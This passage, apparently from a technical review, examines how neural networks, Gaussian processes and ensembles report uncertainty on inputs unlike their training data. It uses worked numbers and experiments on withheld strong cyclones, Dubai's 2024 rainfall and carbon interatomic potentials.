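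Most applications use a stationary kernel, which depends only on the difference between two inputs. A common choice is exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how far the influence of an example reaches. With a single training example and a noise variance of 0.01, the variance at distance d from the example is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)/1.01:

| Distance from the example | Variance with ℓ = 1 | Variance with ℓ = 10 |
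|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The variance rises with distance and then levels off at the prior variance, here 1, while the prediction returns to the prior mean, usually the average of the targets. For a storm unlike any in the records, such a model would forecast roughly average flow, with a standard deviation close to that of the recorded flows. If the flood is ten of those standard deviations above average, the model is badly overconfident even though its reported uncertainty has risen as far as it can. The kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, which is not stationary, reproduces the uncertain line above, and its variance grows without limit.

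The variance also depends heavily on ℓ. In the table, the same single example leaves a variance of either 1.00 or 0.10 at a distance of 3, depending on ℓ. Engineers usually choose ℓ by how well it explains the recorded targets, so in practice the targets do affect the variance, but the same ℓ then applies everywhere. If the function varies slowly in the dense region, the chosen ℓ will be long, and the variance will stay low at distances where the function may have started to change quickly. Haußmann and colleagues point out that the kernel explicitly controls the uncertainty outside the training range. In their toy problem, the Gaussian process also lost its stated coverage there.

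### Why ReLU classifiers grow more confident

A classifier outputs a score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_r)

With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the probability of one class is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The model's confidence is its highest class probability. Softmax depends on the differences between logits, so the straight-line extrapolation of ReLU networks affects their confidence.

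Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input x, a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class tends to 1 as one multiplies x by ever larger numbers. The theorem mainly requires that inputs can grow without limit and that no two classes have identical slopes in any of the network's linear pieces. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine ordinary training violating the second condition.

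The proof follows a straight path outward from the origin. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and its logits are linear within each one. The path eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, every logit is a straight-line function of α, and the one with the steepest slope eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows linearly with α. "Almost any" excludes the few directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope.

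In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that units add to their weighted inputs), multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the logit by α. For example, if an input gives a binary logit of 2, the confidence is 0.88. Making that input five times as large raises the logit to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides every logit by a constant chosen on held-out data. It does not stop confidence from rising as the input gets larger. With a constant of 2, the input only has to be twice as large to reach the same confidence as without scaling.

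The theorem gives no distance at which confidence becomes high, and it does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values have a fixed range. High confidence far from the data can also be correct. A classifier that predicts whether a pond will freeze should be more confident at −40°C than at −1°C, even if its training data never went below −10°C. The problem is that confidence rises in almost every direction, whether or not the data justify it.

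Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from every example, the bumps fade, the logits approach zero, and each class gets nearly the same probability. This is the classification counterpart of how a stationary kernel behaves. With two classes, a bump sharpness γ of 1 and class weights that differ by 10 in total, the confidence is at most 0.51 at any input more than 2.5 units from every training example.

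### Gaussian uncertainty on the last layer

A ReLU classifier can avoid unlimited confidence with a small change. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, keep the trained network but treat the weights of its last layer as uncertain. Let φ(x) be the list of features that the earlier layers compute from x. The logit is the sum of these features multiplied by the last-layer weights. If the weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance S, the logit has mean μᵀφ and variance φᵀSφ. This is the same calculation as for the uncertain line, with features in place of x. Averaging the sigmoid over the distribution gives approximately the sigmoid of

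z(x) = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8)·φᵀSφ)

As the input grows, the features of a ReLU network grow in proportion, and so do both the numerator and the square root. Their ratio therefore levels off. In the example without bias terms, suppose the logit is 2 and its variance is 1 at the original input:

| Input multiplied by | Ordinary confidence | Confidence with an uncertain last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
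| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.954 |
| 20 | Almost exactly 1 | 0.960 |

The limit is the sigmoid of 2/√(π/8), or about 0.96. The confidence stays below 1 but still rises as the input moves away from the data. If it reflected the greater uncertainty there, it would fall towards 0.5. With an initial logit variance of 100, the limit would be 0.58.

Under the general theorem, the limiting confidence is at most the sigmoid of ‖μ‖/√((π/8)·λ), where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of mean weights and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of S, the variance in the direction that the data determine best. If ‖μ‖ is 5 and λ is 0.01, the upper limit is the sigmoid of 80, which is practically 1. The theorem therefore limits confidence but does not guarantee that it will be low, and it covers only binary classification.

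Kristiadi and colleagues obtain S with the Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian at the trained weights and matches its width to the curvature of the log posterior there. If changing a weight slightly makes the data much less probable, the posterior is sharply curved in that direction and the weight gets a small variance. This calculation is exact for the uncertain line. For a network, it is a local approximation around one solution and ignores other, quite different sets of weights that might fit equally well.

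The result also depends on the prior variance of the weights, because a larger variance lowers confidence everywhere, including on familiar inputs. Performance on ordinary held-out data gives no information about distant inputs, so Kristiadi and colleagues chose a variance that also produced low confidence on images of random noise. In binary tests, the average confidence of a handwritten-digit classifier fell from 100 to 67.5 percent on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100, and from 99.9 to 79.4 percent on ordinary test digits.

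With more than two classes, the results varied. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method cut the confidence of a ten-class photograph classifier from 98.7 to 17.4 percent, close to the 10 percent that would mean complete doubt. It cut the confidence of a ten-class digit classifier only from 100 to 99.9 percent, while a Laplace approximation over all layers cut it to 55.6 percent. Kristiadi and colleagues take the tests as a sign that the binary analysis also applies to many classes, but the digit result shows that the last-layer method is not always enough.

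Guaranteed doubt requires a different kind of model. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, mix the classifier's probabilities with equal probabilities for all M classes:

p(y | x) = [p_net(y | x)·p_in(x) + (1/M)·p_out(x)] / [p_in(x) + p_out(x)]

Here p_in and p_out estimate the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Each is a sum of bell curves, with wider curves for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the input is a single number x and each density has one curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar inputs and 3 for unfamiliar ones. At the centre, the classifier gets 75 percent of the weight. At x = 5 it gets about 0.004 percent, so even if it gives one class a probability of 1, the final confidence in a two-class problem is 0.50002.

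Meinke and Hein prove that their classifier's confidence tends to 1/M far from the training data, where M is the number of classes, and they calculate a distance beyond which it is close to that value. Their method needs examples of unfamiliar inputs, which they took from a collection of 80 million small images. The proof covers only inputs far from the training data, so it gives no guarantee for a sparse region inside the training range.

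In regression, uncertainty in the last layer's weights gives the prediction itself a variance of φᵀSφ. Far from the training data, the standard deviation of a ReLU network's prediction grows in proportion to distance. That is fast enough if the true function is a straight line with an unknown slope, but too slow if it is a curve. In the earlier example of x² continued along its tangent, the error grows ninefold between x = 8 and x = 16, while a standard deviation proportional to x only doubles.

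### Networks that output their own variance

The methods above estimate epistemic uncertainty and take the noise as given or estimate it separately. A network can also learn how noise varies between inputs. David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed a network with two outputs in 1994, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The usual way to train it is to minimise the Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

L = (1/N) Σ [ ½ log σ²(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − μ(xᵢ))² / (2σ²(xᵢ)) ]

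A large variance reduces the penalty for an error but increases the first term. For a group of similar inputs with a fixed prediction, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error in the group. That average is the noise variance plus (f − μ)², where f is the true function. The loss depends only on their sum, so if the network fits a region badly, the best variance output includes the misfit as if it were noise.

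A high predicted variance then slows further learning. The derivative of the likelihood loss with respect to μ(xᵢ) is (μ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)/σ²(xᵢ), so for a given error, an example's gradient shrinks as its predicted variance grows. Suppose errors are 0.1 in one region and 1 in another, and the predicted variances match the squared errors. Under the mean squared error, the gradient for a badly fitted example is ten times as large as for a well-fitted one. Under the likelihood loss, the gradients are 0.1/0.01 = 10 in the well-fitted region and 1/1 = 1 in the badly fitted one, so the gradient for the badly fitted example is only a tenth as large.

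If the bad region is also sparse, with 1 percent of the examples, the effects multiply. The total magnitude of the pulls from the good region is then about 10 times that from the bad region under the squared error, and 990 times under the likelihood loss.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) showed this failure on a simple function, 0.4·sin(2πx) with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained with the squared error fitted it as well as possible in 100,000 updates. A network trained with the likelihood loss still had not learned part of the wave after 10 million updates. It first found roughly the best straight line and set the variance to match the remaining errors. The fit then improved from one end, and as the variance shrank there, the unfitted part had less and less relative influence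 on training.

A flat line through this wave leaves errors with a variance of 0.08, compared with 0.0001 for the actual noise. An example in a well-fitted stretch therefore gets about 800 times the weight of one in an unfitted stretch.

The same happened in a simulated task of predicting how an object moves when an agent acts on it. The network assigned high uncertainty to a fraction of the examples and in effect ignored them. Seitzer and colleagues found that these were the most important examples in the dataset, because they captured the non-trivial physical interactions. This may be the study's most worrying result for anyone who wants to predict rare events. The reported uncertainty was correctly high on those examples, but the network could have predicted them much better. A network trained with the squared error had a typical error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0192 for one trained with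 the likelihood loss.

They proposed multiplying each example's loss by σ^(2β) and treating this multiplier as a constant when calculating the gradient. Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, and β = 1 gives the mean the same gradient as the squared error. At β = 0.5, the size of the mean's gradient is the error divided by σ, so it is equal for all examples if the variances match the squared errors. This setting reduced the typical error in the object task to 0.0064 and usually gave the best compromise between accurate predictions and accurate uncertainty.

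### Later explanations of the failure

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, reproduced the failure on the sine wave and offered a second explanation. Suppose 100 measurements are scattered around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another 100 around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model can have a separate variance for each group but only one mean for both. The loss then has two local minima, one with the mean near 2 and a lower one with the mean near 5. If gradient descent starts near 2, it will stay there, and the model will assign the measurements around 5 a standard deviation of about 3, thirty times the true value.

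Sluijterman and colleagues recommend starting training with a warm-up in which the variance stays fixed and only the mean changes, as Nix and Weigend had already suggested. This solved the problem on the sine wave, as did penalizing the variance part of the network more strongly than the mean part. Sluijterman and colleagues defend the likelihood loss itself, because giving more weight to precise measurements makes an estimate more accurate. The loss causes trouble when it is used before the network predicts well, because a low variance then indicates a good fit rather than low noise.

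A network with enough flexibility can also fail in the opposite way. If it passes exactly through one training point, the loss there reduces to ½ log σ², which falls without limit as σ² approaches zero. In *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) prove that for an idealised model with unlimited flexibility, the loss has no finite minimum without regularisation, and that regularising only the mean or only the variance does not solve this. As they changed the strength of the regularisation, fitted models switched abruptly between passing through every point with almost no reported noise and drawing a flat line with all variation treated as noise. Good solutions lay in a fairly narrow range in between.

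An earlier version of this work, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, connects the problem to sparse regions. In its solution, the curvature of the fitted mean at x is proportional to

p(x)·r(x)/σ²(x)

where p is the density of training examples and r is the remaining error. Low density and high reported variance both flatten the fit. For the same error, a region with a tenth of the density and three times the reported standard deviation gets a ninetieth of the curvature. This formula requires a roughness penalty that applies equally across the input space. The paper's stated objective weights the penalty by density as well, and in that case p(x) cancels wherever the density is locally constant. The claim about sparse regions therefore depends on which kind of penalty better describes real training.

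In the most recent reply, *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) question how common the failure is. They generally did not see it in large networks trained until the mean predictions stopped improving. Longer training cannot be the whole explanation, because 10 million updates did not help on the sine wave. Network size may matter more, since Seitzer and colleagues also found that larger networks tended to fit better.

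Jordahn and colleagues instead saw the opposite failure. Networks that fitted their training data closely reported variances near zero, which were far too small on new data. They propose training the mean first, freezing it, and then fitting the variance to the mean's errors on held-out examples. This should give more realistic variances on common inputs, but it may help less on rare ones, where the held-out data are usually as sparse as the training data.

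None of these remedies determines what the variance output does outside the training range, where it extrapolates like any other fitted function. Many of these networks output log σ², which in a ReLU network continues in a straight line. If that line rises by 1 per unit of distance, the reported standard deviation is about 12 times as large 5 units past the edge of the range, and if it falls by 1 per unit, about a twelfth as large. Whether it rises or falls depends on how the noise happened to vary near the edge, so the reported uncertainty can fall as the error grows.

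### Why ensemble members should disagree

Training makes every network in an ensemble predict roughly the recorded value at each training example. The networks also agree on nearby inputs, because a network's output rarely changes much over a short distance. Farther away, the data constrain the networks less, so their predictions can still differ because of their random starting weights.

The kernel model of training makes this precise. If a very wide network starts as the random function f₀ and trains until it fits every example exactly, its final prediction at x* is

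f₀(x*) + k*ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

Here y lists the targets, f₀(X) lists the starting outputs at the training inputs, and k* and K now contain values of the neural tangent kernel. The first term is the starting output at x*, and the second is the correction from training. Subtracting one member's prediction from another's cancels y, so the disagreement between members depends on the inputs and the random starts but not on the targets, much as in a Gaussian process. The correction removes the starting differences completely at a training input, but leaves most of them in place where the kernel values in k* are small.

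The formula also shows how disagreement can fail to reveal error. If every member starts with an output of zero everywhere, they all end up as the same function and agree at any distance from the data. Members that start close to zero will disagree only slightly, however wrong they are. Real networks may disagree more because they learn different features from different starting weights, an effect the kernel model leaves out.

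Beyond the training range, each member of a ReLU ensemble continues in a nearly straight line with its own slope. Suppose the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 at the edge of that range, and their slopes have an independent standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the predictions is then 0.51 one unit past the edge and 5.0 ten units past it, so growing disagreement can signal that an input is unfamiliar. But if the true function is x², the edge is at x = 4 and the average member follows the tangent there, the error of the average prediction grows from 1 to 100 over the same distance, or from about twice the disagreement to about twenty times.

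### What the disagreement measures

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, examined which sources of uncertainty an ensemble captures in classification. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Entropy is high when the classes have similar probabilities. If one member gives a class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the difference is 0.37. If both give it 0.5, the difference is zero because their predictions are the same, even though each is uncertain.

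Jain and Bates randomly reweighted the training examples to estimate the effect of drawing a different dataset, which a standard ensemble leaves out. For most tasks, they made 25 reweighted versions of the data and trained 25 networks on each, to separate variation between datasets from variation between random starts.

On average, the part due to the data was 11 percent as large as the part due to training randomness for a set of small photographs, 30 percent for a much larger set of photographs, 37 percent for news articles and 66 percent for images of skin lesions. Disagreement within an ordinary ensemble was 84 to 98 percent as large as the part due to training randomness and ranked the test inputs in nearly the same order. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty.

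That conclusion is weaker for rare inputs. An ordinary ensemble missed the largest share of uncertainty on the skin-lesion task, which had by far the fewest training images, at 900. The tasks differ in other ways, but an ensemble could also miss a large share in a sparse region of a large dataset. The theory behind the method also assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities, so it leaves out errors that every possible ensemble member would share.

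### What the members have in common

Errors that all ensemble members share do not show up in their disagreement, as in the river ensemble. These errors can come from a missing input such as soil moisture, from a gauge that understates high flows, or from training that stops before any member has learned the trend in a sparse region. A shared activation function can also limit disagreement. Tanh networks all level off far from the data, so their disagreement stops growing there.

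Engineers often train several last layers on top of one network to save computing time. If that network produces the same features for an unfamiliar input as for a familiar one, each last layer gives the same prediction for both, so the layers disagree exactly as little on the unfamiliar input as on the familiar one. The variance φᵀSφ of an uncertain last layer is also the same for both inputs, because it depends on the input only through the features φ.

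According to Jordahn and colleagues, a network trained to predict the mean need not keep information that does not affect the mean. In their example, one input determines the average outcome and a second determines only the spread around it. The network can discard the second input without making its predictions any worse, but its features then do not show whether that input's value is ordinary or extreme. The researchers therefore estimate the variance from the intermediate layers as well, where more of the information may survive.

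Separately trained ensemble members can also converge on similar functions. Haußmann and colleagues describe repulsive ensembles, which penalize members during training for making similar predictions. The penalty makes the members cover a wider range of functions that fit the data, but it cannot supply a missing input or correct a biased gauge.

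## Experiments that withhold extreme examples or shift the inputs

The theory above describes idealised networks, so researchers test how real ones behave on unfamiliar inputs by altering the test inputs or removing one kind of example from the training data. When they remove examples, they can also train a second network as a control, with the same number of examples removed at random. If only the first network fails, the cause is the kind of example that is missing, not the amount of data. Records from working systems seldom allow this comparison, because nobody knows how well the system would have done with the missing examples.

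### Drift towards the best constant guess

The optimal constant is the output that would minimise the average training loss if a network had to give the same output for every input. Under squared error, it is the average target. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data. For a network that outputs a mean and a variance, it is the mean and variance of all the training targets.

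Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that predictions often drift towards this constant as inputs become less like the training data. They used eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The shifts included blurred or noisy images, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by different users. They trained each network to minimise squared error, the Gaussian likelihood loss, or cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier for giving the correct class a low probability.

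To measure a shift, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the training inputs from the test inputs. The score is the average probability it gives, over the test inputs, that an input came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier can't distinguish the two sets, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the optimal constant for all three losses.

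Two of the tasks were regression, both with the likelihood loss. On UTKFace, the network learned to estimate a person's age from the original face photographs, and the test photographs were increasingly blurred. On SkinLesionPixels, it estimated the size of a skin lesion from a magnified image, and the test images came from patients in other countries. In both cases, the predicted distribution moved towards the distribution of all the training targets. That distribution is usually much wider than the range of plausible values for one clear image, so the reported uncertainty should rise as the prediction approaches it.

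As with a Gaussian process far from its data, this default is cautious for typical cases but not for extreme ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training ages average 33 with a standard deviation of 20. The network would then predict about 33 ± 20 for a badly blurred face. If the person is 80, the estimate of 33 is 47 years too low.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure of shift would give a high score to a test set made up of one familiar subgroup, even though a network might predict it well. On the Amazon reviews, they kept only the shifted examples that the model had misclassified. This probably favours their hypothesis, because classifiers tend to be less confident on inputs they get wrong.

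### Shrinking signals and dominant biases

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to three steps:

1. After training, the weights of a layer respond strongly to only a few combinations of incoming values, which are the ones that training examples produce.
2. An unfamiliar input produces other combinations, so the weighted values come out smaller. The loss accumulates over the layers. If each of four layers passed on 70 percent of the usual strength, only 24 percent would remain.
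3. Bias terms do not depend on the input, so they dominate the output when the signal is weak. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant.

These effects appeared in experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, and a larger photograph classifier showed the same trends. So did networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale internal values. The supporting proof covers deep ReLU networks for two-class problems. It shows that the output becomes small if an unfamiliar input falls outside the few directions that the weights favour, but it does not show that unfamiliar inputs fall outside those directions.

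Some shifts do not move predictions toward the constant. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to mislead a network, produced stronger internal signals than the original digits, and predictions farther from the constant. The age network also moved away from the constant when the photographs contained impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. It predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Predictions therefore seem to drift toward the constant when a shift weakens the features that a network has learned to use, and away from it when a shift strengthens them.

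The drift can be useful if the constant corresponds to a cautious decision. In one test, a system received a reward of 1 for classifying an image correctly, −4 for classifying it incorrectly, and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant decision is to abstain. A network that predicted these rewards abstained more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained and earned much less on the shifted images.

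When disasters are rare, the constant decision that does the least harm on average may be never to warn, which is dangerous when a disaster does come. Suppose floods occur on one day in 1,000 and a missed flood does as much harm as 100 false alarms. Never warning then does as much harm per day, on average, as 0.1 false alarms, while always warning produces an average of 0.999 false alarms per day. A network that drifted to the best constant decision on unfamiliar weather would issue no warning.

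### Why some networks drift and others diverge

These results seem to conflict with the straight-line extrapolation of ReLU networks and with Hein's theorem, under which a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 1 as its input grows. The experiments differ in the number of inputs, the architecture and the kind of shift.

The effect of architecture is clearest when there are few inputs. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's values from each value, then divides the results by the values' standard deviation. Doubling a very large input roughly doubles all the values, but the division cancels this, so later layers receive almost the same numbers as before. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved that one such layer anywhere in a very wide ReLU network keeps the network's average output bounded, however distant the input.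 Without one, some training sets make the output grow without limit. In tests on a line, a parabola and a sine wave, the predictions of ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those of networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

They also withheld extreme inputs from a real dataset of 45,730 protein structures. The networks learned to predict a measure of structural deviation from nine physical and chemical features, training only on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. On held-out proteins below that limit, all the networks explained about 60 percent of the variance. On larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation explained 50 percent and those without it explained 31 percent. Errors grew with surface area for every network, most steeply for those without layer normalisation.

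Bounded output alone probably does not explain the improvement. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, also gives bounded predictions, because a tree's output stops changing beyond its last split, but it explained only 27 percent of the variance on the larger proteins. Ziomek and colleagues note that some problems call for continuing a linear trend, and they do not claim that levelling off is generally correct.

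When inputs have many dimensions, a network's output may not grow noticeably within the range that tests cover. Ziomek and colleagues point out that their proof of unlimited growth uses training inputs that point in similar directions from the origin, whereas high-dimensional inputs are often nearly perpendicular. The kernel is also nearly constant at moderate distances when inputs have many dimensions. This would help explain why Kang and colleagues saw drift even without normalisation.

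*Exactness at Inference* also points out that softmax bounds a classifier's output, but this does not explain the drift, because a bounded probability can settle at 1 as easily as at the class's share of the training data. The kind of shift explains it better, since scaling up an input, as in Hein's theorem, eventually strengthens the network's internal signals, while blur removes detail and can weaken them. The same network could therefore become more confident under one shift and less confident under the other.

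| Inputs and model | Shift | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Few inputs, ReLU regression without normalisation | Values beyond the training range | Continues in a nearly straight line |
| Few inputs, ReLU regression with layer normalisation | Values beyond the training range | Levels off |
| ReLU classifier covered by Hein's theorem | Inputs multiplied by ever larger numbers | Confidence approaches 1 |
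| Image networks, with or without normalisation | Blur, rotation or a new style | Drifts towards the optimal constant |
| Image networks | Adversarial changes, or impulse noise on faces | Can move away from the constant |

A record rainstorm is more like a scaled-up input than a blurred one, so a flood model with many inputs will not necessarily drift to its average. If it does, the error may be harder to notice. *Exactness at Inference* argues that a plausible mid-range prediction arouses less suspicion than one that visibly diverges.

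### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Weather models offer a more realistic test of training without extremes. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that it does not appear in the historical record. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead and uses each forecast as the input for the next. The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

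The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues removed every snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the training data, including roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the top three levels of the five-level hurricane scale. They then tested forecasts of 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, which they treated as Category 5.

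They trained five networks on each of five datasets, 25 in all, and started each forecast from 51 slightly different initial states:

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About as good as with complete data |
| All strong tropical storms removed | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
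| Strong Western Pacific storms removed | Many Pacific storms fell well below 970 hPa |
| Strong North Atlantic storms removed | Much better in the Atlantic than with all strong storms removed |

The random removal shows that a smaller dataset did not cause the failure. It also raised the share of snapshots with strong storms from about a quarter to a third, but the forecasts did not clearly improve.

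With complete training data, or with data removed at random, almost all of the 255 forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 predicted that the pressure would fall below 970 hPa. When strong storms were left out of training, every forecast showed the hurricane weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for the whole five days. A forecaster using these predictions would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

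When the networks trained without strong storms started a forecast from a storm stronger than any in training, the storm weakened towards the intensities in the training data rather than simply returning to average weather. When they started from a weaker storm, its pressure fell to about 8 hPa below the training limit before intensification nearly stopped. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation became unstable.

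Ordinary tests would have missed the problem. All versions had similar accuracy for global weather and for storms of Categories 1 and 2, and the version trained without strong storms predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the version trained on the complete data. A cyclone's path depends mainly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The training data without strong tropical storms still contained many cyclones outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the network predict strong tropical storms. Tropical cyclones get their energy from condensing water vapour, and their winds strengthen markedly as the pressure falls. Cyclones at higher latitudes form from contrasts between warm and cold air, and can have low pressure with fairly weak winds. The training data therefore lacked the combination of low pressure and other variables found in strong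 tropical storms.

Strong storms in another ocean basin were more useful. The version trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted that every storm tested there would strengthen, and on 3 of 13 it did about as well as the complete version. This was a severe test because the Western Pacific accounted for about 51 percent of the snapshots removed in the global experiment. The North Atlantic accounted for only 9 percent, so the version trained without strong North Atlantic storms still had most of the strong storms. Sun and colleagues found the transfer between basins surprising because the inputs implicitly contain information about location.

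They also checked whether the forecasts obeyed gradient-wind balance, the relation between pressure and wind that real cyclones approximately satisfy. Within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, neither the model trained on all the data nor the one trained without strong storms reproduced this balance. Violating it therefore does not explain why only one of them failed, and enforcing it might not help with unseen storms.

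The experiment used only one model, which was trained on storms no stronger than Category 2 and tested on Category 5 storms. It does not show how well a network would forecast a storm only slightly stronger than any in its training data.

### Dubai's rainfall and learning from other places

In April 2024, Dubai had rainfall far above anything in the local training data of current weather models. ERA5 gives a peak of 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 kilometres wide; the earlier maximum was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such an event occurs there about once in 150 years, with a 90 percent interval of 38 to 140,000 years.

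Five days ahead, the neural weather models GraphCast and AIFS both predicted a peak above 50 mm. A third model, FuXi, predicted about 25 mm at that range and 44 mm one day ahead. It would be easy to conclude that GraphCast and AIFS had extrapolated from lighter rain, but the researchers distinguish two possible routes:

- Extrapolation means predicting the unprecedented intensity from weaker events in the same area.
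- Translocation means predicting it from comparable or stronger events of the same kind in other areas.

Dubai's storm came from an extratropical cyclone, and the training data contained many such storms elsewhere with equal or heavier rain, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The storm was therefore a regional gray swan but not a global one. Wind and humidity in Dubai were each within their previous local range, but their combination was new to the area and carried an unprecedented amount of moisture north.

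To test for translocation, the researchers continued GraphCast's training on altered data from 2008 to 2017. They capped rainfall at 30 mm in 12 hours for storms outside Dubai that resembled the city's April 2024 storm, and left Dubai's own records unchanged. The retrained model's forecast for the April 2024 storm peaked only slightly above 30 mm. The model still predicted the storm's circulation correctly, and its global accuracy over 72 test dates barely changed.

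This is good evidence that distant storms affect the Dubai forecast, but altering the records of those storms differs from withholding them. The model learned from the altered records, falsely, that storms of this kind never bring more than 30 mm. A model that had never encountered those storms might have predicted more. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that retraining from scratch without the stronger storms would be a clearer test, but it was too expensive.

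They also suggest that translocation may be a form of interpolation inside the network. If GraphCast represents storms in different places in similar ways, its internal representation of the Dubai storm may have been close to those of storms in its training data. This would fit Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that predictions tend to be more accurate for inputs that are closer to the training data in the last hidden layer, but nobody has yet checked this for the Dubai storm.

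### Which missing examples matter

The cyclone and Dubai experiments suggest that a missing example matters most when no other example combines a similar physical process with similar intensity. Weaker tropical cyclones were not intense enough, and cyclones outside the tropics with similarly low pressure involved a different process. Location mattered less, so withholding a region is a poor test of extrapolation unless the tester also looks for close counterparts elsewhere. In the same way, leaving out one chemical element often left similar materials in the training data.

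Having such examples does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Among similar storms from 2020 to 2023, Sun and colleagues examined the five with the heaviest rain, about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data contained even heavier rain. As with the 603 record river days, part of the gap probably arises because the storms were chosen by their observed rainfall. Another part may come from smoothing. If a model predicts a sharp burst of rain slightly in the wrong place, squared error penalises it both for the rain that did not fall there and for the rain it missed elsewhere. Training therefore favours forecasts of broader, weaker rain. FuXi's better forecast one day ahead suggests that smoothing, rather than a lack of examples, caused much of its error for Dubai.

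Researchers can use a simulated climate to check how often extremes should occur. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a network on 100 years of output from a physical climate model and compared its heat waves with those in 50,000 simulations from the same physical model. The network got the frequency wrong even for heat waves that occur about once a decade. The 100 years of training data should contain about ten of these, so the absence of extremes from the data cannot be the only cause of the error. Although the network got the size and frequency of extremes wrong, its forecasts ranked developing weather patterns well enough to show which were likely to become severe heat waves.

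## Experiments that compare reported uncertainty with actual error

Several groups have tested whether a network's reported uncertainty grows as fast as its error as inputs move outside the dense part of the training data. The tests require correct answers for inputs the network has never seen, so many groups calculate those answers with simulations or formulas.

### Networks that predict the energy of carbon

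An interatomic potential is a function that gives the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. Physicists can calculate this energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method, but DFT is too slow for large simulations. They therefore train neural networks on DFT results and use them to run the simulations.

In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict the energy of carbon structures. The dataset has 4,788 arrangements of atoms: 2,366 of single-layer graphene, 837 of double-layer graphene, 742 of graphite and 843 of diamond. The arrangements came from simulations of crystals at 300 to 1,500 kelvin, plus graphene sheets stretched or compressed by up to 3 percent. For each atom, the network takes in 51 numbers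 that describe the neighbours within 5 ångströms and outputs that atom's share of the total energy. The network has three hidden layers of 128 tanh units each.

They built ensembles of 100 members in four ways:

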